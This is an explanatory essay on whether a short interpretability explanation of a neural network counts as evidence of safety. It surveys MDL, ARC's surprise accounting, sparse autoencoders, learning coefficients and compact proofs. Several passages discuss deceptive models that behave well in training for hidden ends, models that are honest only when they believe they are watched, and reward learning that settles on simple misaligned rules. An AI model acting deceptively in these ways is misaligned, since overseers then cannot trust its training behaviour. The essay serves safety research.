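# Should the complexity of a model's best explanation count as safety evidence?

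## What does it mean to treat a short explanation as safety evidence?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Engineers write the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, but not the method the finished network uses to answer a question or play a move, so researchers have to work out that method by examining the network's internal workings. Some of the explanations they have found fit on a page and others are long lists of special cases, but most of what large models do has no explanation yet.

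One proposal is to use the length of the best available explanation of a model's behaviour on some task as evidence about safety. A few lines that account for everything the model does count in its favour, while a long explanation full of exceptions is a reason for concern.

Treating a short explanation as safety evidence relies on the intuition that hidden misconduct takes more to explain than honest behavior, which can easily fail. If a bakery's till balances every evening, the cashier may simply be putting every payment in the drawer. Or the cashier may be taking cash out on quiet afternoons, keeping a private tally, watching for the owner's car and putting the money back before the count. Both explanations fit the record, but the second needs extra parts, and those are the parts the owner would worry about. However, an honest cashier's work also takes a long explanation if it includes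 refunds, tips, foreign coins and a float for the market stall. And it takes only a short explanation to describe a thief who pockets whatever comes in after the count.

### What counts as an explanation

The weights are already a complete description of a network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out how odd it is that researchers can read every number, repeat every calculation exactly and intervene wherever they like, and still not understand the system. An explanation therefore has to describe how the model produces its behaviour, which a full record does not do, and be precise enough to predict that behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want something close to pseudocode, which a programmer could imagine tidying up and running.

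Many explanations take the form of a model circuit, the subset of a network's components said to be responsible for a behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as a graph cut out of the network's full computation. The nodes are components, such as attention heads (units that move information between positions in a text), or features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept), and the edges are the flows of information between them. In a well-known example, two attention heads working together let a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in its prompt. Researchers usually judge a model circuit by whether it recovers the model's performance on a set of test questions. A Boolean circuit, by contrast, is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates, whose size is the number of gates. Theorists use it to reason about the resources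 that computations require in general.

An explanation can predict every output of a model and still be wrong about how the model produces them. For example, a small network can learn to add on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The explanation "It adds the two numbers and takes the remainder" is short and always gives the right answer. But Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes how researchers found a different method in the network's weights, one from Fourier analysis that in effect turns numbers into rotations and combines those. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the mechanism the model uses, not just its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this checkable layer by layer. Over a stated range of inputs, the intermediate values that follow from the explanation should closely match the values the network computes.

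Safety researchers care about how a model works because its outputs can mislead them. A deceptive model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, and it may stop when conditions change. Christiano (2018), in *Open question*, gave an early description. A search for an algorithm that has predicted well in the past turns up one that predicts well because only good predictors survive; under different conditions, its "predictions" may be whatever helps its own ends. During training, such a model can look like an honest one. Barez and colleagues give this as a reason to look inside models, since neither training on human feedback nor red-teaming (testers trying to provoke bad behaviour) is robust against it. The same difficulty can arise without deception. Levine notes that two networks with equally low training error can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending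 on which algorithm each learned in training.

### Length in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits it takes to write it down in a fixed language. Suppose a sender and receiver agree on a small language for transmitting strings of 64 binary digits. A message that opens with 1 means "repeat the next two digits until the string is full". A message that opens with 0 means "here is the whole string". The string 010101… then takes three bits to send (1, 0, 1). A string from 64 coin tosses will almost certainly take 65, the opening 0 and then every digit.

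A cleverer language would not help with most coin-toss strings, because there are too few short descriptions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the general rule that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. The same limit applies to strings. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible strings, at most 2⁵⁴, or less than one in a thousand, can have a description of 54 bits or fewer.

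Real data are seldom perfectly regular, and minimum description length (MDL) is a rule for dealing with that. It tells the user to choose the hypothesis H that minimises the bits for the hypothesis plus the bits for the data D given the hypothesis:

L(H) + L(D | H)

If two digits of the alternating string are flipped, the hypothesis "it alternates" still takes three bits, but the sender must also list the exceptions, using six bits for how many there are and six for the position of each. The total is 3 + 18 = 21 bits, well under the 65 needed to spell the string out, so the rule still selects the alternating pattern, with two exceptions. With ten exceptions the total reaches 69 bits, and spelling the string out is shorter.

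In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) apply the rule to neural networks, with the model's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the hypothesis. They measure an explanation's complexity by the bits needed to state it, and its lack of faithfulness by the bits needed to correct its errors. They then look for the least complex explanation that meets a minimum level of faithfulness, rather than minimising the sum of the two. Some minimum is essential, because "It is a mathematical function" is true of every part of every network and is about as short as an explanation can be. Correcting only the final outputs would still allow the mistake about the clock-face network, so they require enough detail to reconstruct each component that the explanation covers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for mathematical explanations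 of neural networks, scores explanations with a similar two-part sum that it calls surprise accounting.

All of these lengths depend on the language. If the sender and receiver had agreed beforehand on a short name for one particular coin-toss string, that string's description would have been as short as the alternating one's. Any general-purpose programming language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so switching languages adds at most a constant. Theorists often dismiss the dependence on language for this reason, but Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, is unsure when the constant is safe to ignore. This doubt seems fair. If the shortest explanations of two models differ by 50 bits and the translator is several thousand bits long, switching languages could change which explanation is shorter.

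The language of an explanation meant for people includes whatever the reader already knows. A phrase is enough to explain the clock-face network's method to a mathematician, but most other people would need a chapter. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity in this sense varies with the interpreter's goals, background and computing power. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also caution that a zip file is shorter than the original document but doesn't help anyone understand it better.

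There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, a study of how network complexity changes during training, explains that compressing a string puts an upper bound on its complexity, and that better compression tightens the bound without showing that the bound equals the true complexity. In practice, then, the length of a model's "best explanation" is the length of the best one found so far.

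### The complexity of what?

People who call a model simple may be talking about its behaviour, its weights, the explanation of how it works, its goal or its computing time. A model can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another, as chess shows. One line describes the behaviour of a perfect player: it makes a winning move whenever there is one. A program that tries every continuation to the end of the game can play this way. It is short and easy to explain, but it would take too long for any computer to run. A neural network that plays strongly may choose a move in a fraction of a second, but it has millions of weights, and an explanation of how they select a move could be very long. The program and the network have the same simple goal, which is to win the game.

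Even the complexity of the weights alone can be measured in several ways. The crudest measure is storage, which is the number of weights times the bits used for each. Carlsmith prefers to count only the parameters that a network uses for the algorithm in question, and distinguishes this count from the length of the program that would result from rewriting the algorithm in a language such as Python. Of the two, the program is more like an explanation. *Simple versus Short* warns that the complexity measure in the Bayesian theory of neural networks is different again. In at least one setting, it favours solutions that correct their own errors while running, not just solutions with short descriptions.

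Carlsmith also objects to people calling a hypothesis "simple" when they only mean that it was likely from the start. Calling safe models "simple" in this sense assumes that they are common, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The understanding claim is that a short explanation shows that researchers understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend it on philosophical grounds in their first paper and its sequel, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). On their view, good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. For example, anyone who has a pendulum's equation and starting position can throw away the table of measurements. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) turns this idea into a measurement. It examines one block of a network that does clock-face addition and measures how much computation is needed to check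 the block's behaviour on every possible input. Running all the inputs is the baseline and earns no credit for understanding. The further an explanation reduces the computation below that baseline, the better the researchers have understood the block. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) makes a similar point about mathematical proofs of a network's accuracy: a shorter proof of the same result offers more insight into why the network succeeds.

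None of these works infers that a model with a shorter explanation is safer, since a dangerous model can also be understood. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, sets out the group's plan to use explanations to predict how models will behave. Researchers who know why a model's answers are good in training can work out when the answers will go bad. For instance, they might find that the model tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. That explanation would be useful and alarming regardless of its length.

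The safety claim is that a simple model is safer than a complex one. Few people defend it outright. Christiano came closest in 2018, when he suspected that the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem would not be deceptive, but he posed this as an open question and limited it to simplicity measured by the amount of computation. He was "pretty convinced" that deceptive programs are a real problem for methods that favour short programs without limiting their running time. Hubinger (2019) argues in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that, for a hard enough task, the shortest program is probably a powerful optimiser with a very simple objective, and that most simple objectives are not ones people would want pursued. Both therefore expect the safety claim to fail when "simple" has its most literal meaning, a short program.

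*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that large neural networks are unsafe because any theory of one would be hugely complex. The theory would depend on the values of billions of weights, and no amount of testing could establish it well enough to extrapolate to new cases. The paper also holds that neither better engineers nor a superintelligent AI could remove this obstacle. Christiano disagrees in *Returning to ARC*, arguing that although a model with trillions of parameters is far beyond anything mathematicians have tried to explain, the difference is one of quantity. Even if the pessimistic argument is right, it shows only that complexity should lower trust. It doesn't follow that simplicity should raise trust, since a very simple machine, such as a landmine, can still be dangerous.

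The training claim is that training which favours simplicity produces safer models. The hope, as Hubinger states it, is to arrange training so that an aligned model (one that pursues what its designers intend) is much more likely than a misaligned one. A deceptive model might have to spend time checking whether it is still in training, so a heavy penalty on running time might weed it out. Hubinger argues, however, that such a penalty cannot be the entire solution. Barnett (2019), in *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, discusses a related scheme that penalises a network during training when no small decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no questions) approximates it well. Its purpose is to make networks easier to inspect, so it belongs with the understanding claim even though it works through training.

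*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to expect the training claim to fail in some cases. In its theory, training can settle on a misaligned policy instead of the best, aligned one if the misaligned policy is simple enough by comparison. For example, a system that learns to score answers from human ratings may learn "longer is better" because that rule is much simpler than a real standard of quality. The training claim could also fail while the safety claim held if developers penalised the wrong kind of complexity, such as the number of weights when the danger lay in the complexity of the goal.

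### What would make it evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio says how much more. Let E be the observation that researchers have found an explanation of a model's behaviour no longer than a given number of bits, in a stated language and at a stated level of faithfulness. Let "safe" mean that the model will not cause some specified harm in the conditions of its use. The strength of E as evidence is then

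P(E | safe) / P(E | unsafe)

A short explanation is evidence of safety only if this ratio is greater than 1, meaning that a safe model is more likely than an unsafe one to have such an explanation. A ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against safety. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is safe by the ratio gives the updated odds. Knowing how likely a safe model is to have a short explanation is not enough, because an unsafe model may be just as likely to have one. For example, an honest cashier's till will nearly always balance, but so will the till of a cashier who takes money and always puts it back before the count, so an owner who sees only a balanced till cannot tell which cashier is honest.

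## How is the length of an explanation measured?

Using that ratio requires counting the bits in an explanation, and researchers disagree about what to count. One method, ARC's surprise accounting, scores what ARC calls heuristic explanations, which are looser than proofs. Its rules are definite enough to apply by hand to a small example.

A proof about a neural network has to allow for every way in which its parts might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Often that means proving that some pattern does not exist, which is notoriously hard. For instance, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the assumption that there are no patterns except the ones someone has pointed out. For π the guess is a tenth, and it would change if someone found a pattern in the digits. Interpretability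 researchers already reason like this when they find one curve-detecting neuron feeding into another and assume that no unnoticed neuron cancels the signal. ARC tried the approach on a small network that picks the largest number in a list, and the resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the lower bounds from proofs were.

Surprise accounting scores such an explanation with a sum:

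total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit and a certainty carries none. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation must include, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once those coincidences are known.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

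Jacob Hilton's worked example for ARC is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its two halves have the same shape and read the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one more gate produces the half's output. A final gate combines the two outputs. Some wires also have a NOT, which flips the value they carry. The circuit outputs TRUE whatever the inputs are, although its arrangement looks random.

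There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss and takes one bit to specify, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

One thing to notice is that the final gate is an OR and not an AND. That costs one bit, since it could have been either. An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both of its inputs are FALSE, so on random inputs it outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. Each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits, and the total falls by more than half:

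1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The next pattern is in the NOTs. Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs of wires that enter the circuit, one wire has a NOT and the other doesn't. In every later pair, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. There are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs, counting the two wires into the final gate, and the wires in each pair could have matched or differed. Pointing out the pattern therefore takes 15 bits, or 16 with the bit for the OR.

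Those 15 bits turn out to buy very little. The two halves start from opposite values. Roughly speaking, they stay opposite where their corresponding gates are of different types and lose the connection where the gates are of the same type. Someone who hasn't yet looked at the gate types has to assume an even mix, so the correlation between the halves goes from −1 to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE drops from 0.25 to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875, which leaves a 0.78125 chance of TRUE:

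16 + 256 log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

The last pattern is in the gates themselves. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the other way round. There are seven pairs of gates, so this costs seven more bits. Now everything fits together, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". The bottom half computes the exact opposite of the top half, one of the two is always TRUE, and the final OR is therefore always TRUE. No surprise remains:

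23 + 0 = 23 bits

A search for explanations can fail if it discards steps that bring little immediate improvement. On the way to 23 bits, the pattern of NOTs improved the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but a researcher who dropped it as worthless would have missed the full explanation.

Hilton could tell that there was no need to look beyond the 23-bit explanation because he had built the circuit. He had, in effect, made a random two-way choice for each of the seven gates in the top half and for whether to put a NOT on each of its 14 wires. He then copied the top half, negated the copy and joined the two with an OR. For a bottom half to match by luck, all 21 choices would have to come out right. The other two bits are for the final OR and for the pair of wires leading into it. A random circuit of this shape would have the whole pattern about once in 2²³ tries, or about eight million.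 ARC's general rule is to compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. In a neural network the selection happens during training, so ARC expects to have to build up the explanation while the model trains.

By the same measure, a list of memorised cases is an acceptable explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, as long as no other explanation has a shorter total length.

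### Why the outputs alone are not enough

Minimum description length gives a very different answer if the data are only the circuit's outputs. The shortest hypothesis that fits all 256 outputs is "always output TRUE". If the hypothesis has to be a circuit, "x or not x" works, where x is any one input. Both take only a few bits, but they describe a simpler circuit that happens to behave the same way, and they leave out the given circuit's two opposite halves. In surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed and the explanation has to show why that circuit behaves as it does.

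A summary of a model's outputs, such as "passes every test", does not show whether the model is safe, because it fits an honest model and a deceptive one equally well.

Surprise accounting still needs a behaviour to explain, and nobody can check every input to a large model. ARC suggests looking for the best explanation of what the model does on a sample of inputs, then working out what that explanation implies for the rest. Hilton's circuit shows how this could work. Suppose someone has tried n inputs and seen TRUE each time. An explanation based only on the final OR has a total of 1 + 0.415n bits, while one based on the full pattern has a total of 23 bits. Once n reaches 54, the full pattern has the lower total, and it implies the circuit's output on the 202 untried inputs.

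### Surprising compared with what?

Every total in the example depends on what Hilton calls a reference class, an imagined population of circuits from which this one might have come. In his, each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire has a 50% chance of having a NOT. If the population had two more types of gate, with all four equally common, noticing the final OR would take 2 bits instead of 1. If circuits usually came with a negated copy of their first half, the 21 matching choices would not be surprising, and the same explanation would take 2 bits instead of 23.

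Hilton concedes that his choice is somewhat arbitrary, that this hinders a formal definition, and that the problem is unresolved. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use explanation length as evidence, because a rule such as "no more than 30 bits" means nothing until people agree on a reference class, and the right one for a large language model is far from obvious.

Other parts of the theory have also been hard to make precise. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) consider a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a heuristic argument about it, and returns an estimate of the expression's value. They propose that such an algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them. For two estimation problems, they found barriers to building an accurate estimator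 that meets this requirement.

ARC has since changed its requirements for an explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a "short" explanation may be about as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person. An algorithm uses it to estimate some quantity, such as how often the model will do something catastrophic. The explanation is good enough if the estimate is at least as accurate as one from running the model on random inputs for the same computing time.

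ARC gives a simplified case in which a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating the risk only by running the model would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. ARC also requires good estimates for randomly chosen variants of the question, so that an explanation can't simply state the answer.

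An explanation's size now serves only as an upper limit. In a 2026 reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critique by a former colleague, an ARC researcher hopes for an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter network. Such an explanation could be very useful for safety even if no person understood it. But it would not be short, and its value would come from the accuracy of its estimates.

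Compression is still part of the programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, suggests that the best way to convey a network's structure is probably some form of compression. One candidate measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Its drawback is that a string of coin tosses scores near the maximum even though there is nothing in it to understand. A related measure, sophistication, counts only the length of the program needed to specify a set in which the string is a typical member. Coin tosses then score very low, because they are typical of the set of all strings of the same length, which a short program can specify.

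The researcher's test case is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and a random seed completely describes the network's weights. But running that program means repeating the whole training. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the one before and quicker to run. These ideas are still half-formed, and ARC doesn't yet have a non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding them is practical.

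### Bits for describing activations

Other researchers count the steps in a proof about a network, or the connections in a model circuit. Several have gone back to minimum description length and applied it to the network's internals.

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the list has 768 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite these activations in terms of a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and the autoencoder has to rebuild the original activations from those few. People can recognise many of the features, such as a topic or a language.

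Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a way of sending a message. For each token, the sender lists the active features and the strength of each, and the receiver uses the dictionary to rebuild the activations. The message takes at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength and D is the number of features in the dictionary. One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, with about 65 active at a time. At seven bits for each strength, the message comes to 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision would take 5,376.

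The sparsest possible features don't give the shortest message. If the dictionary had a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, only one feature would be active for each text, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits, for a total of about 2,006. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 for this case, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds, but the ordinary autoencoder's message is shorter than either total.

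The comparison slightly favors the autoencoder. Its message recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two lose nothing. The 1,405 bits also exclude the dictionary, which would take about 154 million bits at eight bits per number. The shorter messages would save that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. That is very little text for a language model, so excluding the dictionary is reasonable here, but it would not be for an explanation of a few dozen cases.

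Interpretability researchers often use sparsity, meaning a low average number of active features (L₀), as a stand-in for how understandable a set of features is. Sparsity and description length can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose that half of all texts are in French, half are about law, and the two are independent. One autoencoder has a feature for French and a feature for law. Another has three features that never occur together: French law, other French texts, and other legal texts. Both reconstruct the activations equally well. The first has one active feature on average and the second has 0.75, so the second is sparser. But the second has a longer description, because encoding each feature separately takes about 2.43 bits per text, compared with two bits for the first.

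The ranking also depends on the data. If nine texts in ten were either both French and legal or neither French nor legal, the three-feature version would need about 1.57 bits and would rank first on both measures. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this a principled way to decide when to split a concept into finer features.

They also tried the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that rebuilt the images equally well. Those with small dictionaries and many active features learned dots and fragments, while those with very large dictionaries and few active features learned near-copies of whole digits from the data. Autoencoders in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging for the understanding claim, since a person might also describe a digit by its strokes. However, these descriptions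 cover only what the activations contain, not what the network does with them. A short list of active features could include "French" and "law" without explaining how the model chooses its next word.

### Bits for parts and wiring

Compositional description length, the measure that Gauderis and colleagues propose, covers what the network does. It treats a model as a diagram of boxes joined by wires and adds up the bits needed to describe the diagram, the bits needed to describe the contents of each box, and the bits needed to explain those contents to a human reader. The first two make up the representation complexity, which depends only on the model and the chosen way of writing it down. The third is the interpretation complexity, which depends on the reader. The sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest explanation.

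Gauderis and colleagues use the example of a small classifier that takes in 64 numbers and gives scores for two animals and two colours. It only multiplies and adds, so tables of numbers describe it completely. They compare three ways of dividing it into boxes connected by wires. Each number in a table adds 8 bits to the explanation's length, and each box or wire adds 16. The first division is one box with a table of 256 numbers. The second has separate boxes for animal and colour, which both use a shared earlier step. The third removes the connection from the shared step to the colour box, which doesn't need it.

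| Way of dividing the classifier | Bits for wiring | Bits for contents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour tangled together | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Animal and colour separate | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

The version with separate paths has the shortest total length, and the single box has the longest. Counting only the wiring would put the single box first, even though it doesn't explain how the classifier tells a colour from an animal. The ranking also depends on how many bits each box or wire adds. Gauderis and colleagues regard their constants as less important than the direction of the result, but at 75 bits or more per box or wire, the single box would also have the shortest total length.

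The explanation can be made shorter than 1,744 bits. Because the classifier only multiplies and adds, one table of 64 numbers can replace the two steps on the animal path. That leaves two boxes and five wires, for a total of 1,136 bits. Whether this is a better explanation depends on what it has to be faithful to. It gives the same scores but omits the intermediate values that the classifier computes on that path, so a researcher who wanted to know about those would need the longer version.

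Under Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion, a shorter representation makes the whole explanation shorter only if it saves at least as many bits as are added by explaining the new parts to a person. Going from the tangled version to the separate one saves 80 bits, so the explanation would get longer if the new parts took 100 more bits to explain. Gauderis and colleagues judge that separating the paths makes nothing harder to interpret in this example, which seems right. This would be much harder to judge for a large model, because nobody has a reliable way to measure in bits how hard something is to understand.

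They address this by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks models in the same order as human difficulty does, any compression is guaranteed to satisfy the criterion. The guarantee depends on that assumption, since a structure that looks easy but isn't would get a short description and still confuse readers.

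### Measuring the network itself

The local learning coefficient can measure the complexity of a trained network before anyone has explained it. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour.

The coefficient, written λ, describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Consider all the settings near a trained network's weights that raise its error by no more than a small amount ε. The volume of this region is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so specifying a point in it takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits. In a network with two weights that both affect the error in the ordinary way, λ is 1. If one of them has no effect, λ is ½, and more complicated kinds of redundancy can lower it to ¼. Making ε about a thousand times smaller then takes 10, 5 or 2.5 more bits, respectively. A network with a low coefficient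 is simple in the sense that its weights can be set roughly and so need few bits.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects λ to minimum description length. It proves that there is a two-part code, one part for the model and one for the data, whose length for n data points exceeds the ideal by λ log n plus smaller terms. The ideal code is one built with knowledge of the distribution the data came from, and the proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces that distribution exactly. Classical versions of the theory use half the number of weights instead of λ, which greatly overstates the complexity of networks with a lot of redundancy.

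Urdshals and colleagues then tested whether estimates of λ track how coarsely the weights can be rounded. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and saved copies from different points in training. For each copy, they looked for the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the rise in error under a fixed limit. Over a large part of training, that number rose in an almost straight line with the estimate of λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This supports the estimates, which can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true λ of a large language model. They caution that their estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

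The measure is attractive because it might distinguish a network that has memorised its training data from one with the same error that has found a general rule, since memorising should use more of the weights. But it doesn't identify the rule, so it can't support the understanding claim by itself. It also depends on the data used to measure the error. Weights that make no difference on those data add nothing to the coefficient, even if they would matter a great deal on other data. And in the Pythia models the coefficient rose during training, so a low value may only mean that a model hasn't learned much.

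## Does a shorter explanation support a stronger guarantee?

Another way to measure an explanation is to turn it into a formal proof about the network and see how long the proof is. The advantage over counting bits is that a wrong explanation can't lead to a false result. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers. Large language models are also transformers, but these have only one layer and one attention head. Each reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. They saw less than 2.5% of the possible lists in training, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time.

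The proofs establish lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of lists". Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. Most of the proof's length comes from the program, so Gross and colleagues measure length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The explanation guides the design of the program. If the explanation is wrong, the program still returns a valid bound, but probably a low one.

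Two of the possible proofs need no explanation of how the network works. One runs the network on all 64⁴ lists, or nearly 17 million, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. The other proves only that the network is right at least 0% of the time, which takes no computation and is true of every network. No proof is shorter, but it works equally well for safe and unsafe networks, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The length of a proof is therefore informative only alongside the bound it achieves. A compact proof uses knowledge of how the network works to get a useful bound with far less computation than running every list.

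### How knowing the mechanism shortens a proof

Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks find the largest number. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each step up multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so a 60 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as a 55. The head copies whatever it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output. The order of the list hardly matters, since average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993 when the researchers removed the effect of position on attention. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, and very few lists contain only those.

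The longest of the compact proofs uses only part of this. The head's output is a weighted average of what each number contributes, so mixing 5s and 12s can't make the output worse than using only the more harmful of the two. For the list 5, 12, 60, 30, the proof therefore checks lists that end in 30, have 60 as their maximum and fill the other places with 60s, 30s and either 5s or 12s, but not both. If the network is right on all of those, it must be right on the original list too.

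The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It assumes the worst about their order, which weakens the guarantee only a little because order hardly matters. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force, which makes it about four million times shorter. On average it guarantees an accuracy of 0.953.

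The other 100 strategies are sub-cubic, meaning they consider only two of the three numbers at a time. They rely much more on the mechanism. Numbers well below the maximum get almost no attention, so the program can treat them all as the most harmful one. If another number is too close to the maximum for this to work, the program counts the network as wrong on that list. One such proof guarantees an accuracy of 0.702 with about 2²¹ operations.

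That figure also depends on knowing which parts of the network vary with which numbers. Suppose one part adds 10 points to a wrong answer's score when the last number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The two effects always cancel, but a program that takes the worst case for each part separately has to allow for 20 points of error. If the researchers know that both effects depend on the last number, they can combine them before taking worst cases and no longer need that allowance. Without this step, the sub-cubic guarantee falls to 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

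| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, worst cases taken separately | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |

The guarantees in the table are averages over the 151 networks. The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. Knowing the mechanism reduces this weakening, as the two sub-cubic proofs of equal length show.

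### How much a proof leaves unexplained

The last column of the table shows what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality, the number of values a proof takes from the network without explaining them. The brute-force proof treats the whole network as a black box that produces 64 scores, one for each possible answer, for each of 2²⁴ lists, which makes 2³⁰ unexplained values. The cubic proof uses the way the network's parts fit together, so it treats only the parts themselves as black boxes. These are mostly three tables of 64 by 64 numbers, which brings the total to about 2¹⁴ unexplained values.

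Across the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. This supports the understanding claim, but Gross and colleagues call the correlation only suggestive. The large differences are between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic group. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the one with the fewest unexplained dimensions is also the longest.

The place where they got stuck seems to me better evidence.

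The researchers could not find a low-compute way to bound the copying step, and they also did not understand how the weights implement that step.

Unexplained dimensionality is calculated as if the explanation's assumptions were true, so a false explanation could score well on it. The tightness of the bound provides a check. Gross and colleagues studied proofs that treat attention as depending only on a number's size, a simplification that fits some networks better than others. On average, the size pattern in the attention table was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. With proof length held fixed, networks with a higher ratio had tighter bounds. For one proof strategy, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound (R² = 0.41), and an increase of 100 in the ratio went with a bound about two percentage points higher. In networks trained on longer lists or a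 wider range of numbers, R² was between 0.22 and 0.42.

These correlations are moderate and concern one simplification of one component, but they separate faithfulness from length, which few other results do. Pooling all the strategies reverses the pattern, and more understanding then goes with looser bounds. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the most compressed, and compression loses detail. A fair comparison of two explanations therefore has to hold either the length or the bound fixed.

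### Small errors that add up

The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices, and multiplying them out is one of the steps that take a lot of computation. A proof can use less computation by keeping only the main pattern in each matrix and bounding the effect of what is left over. The leftovers are small and look like random noise, and they mostly don't reinforce one another when the network runs. But unless someone can show why they don't, the proof has to allow for them reinforcing one another as much as they could.

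The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give an example of how much this matters. Multiplying everything out shows that the leftover noise can change the difference between two entries in a row of the table by at most about 1.8. Bounding the same noise in the same network one matrix at a time gives a limit of about 97, which is so loose that the resulting accuracy bound is useless.

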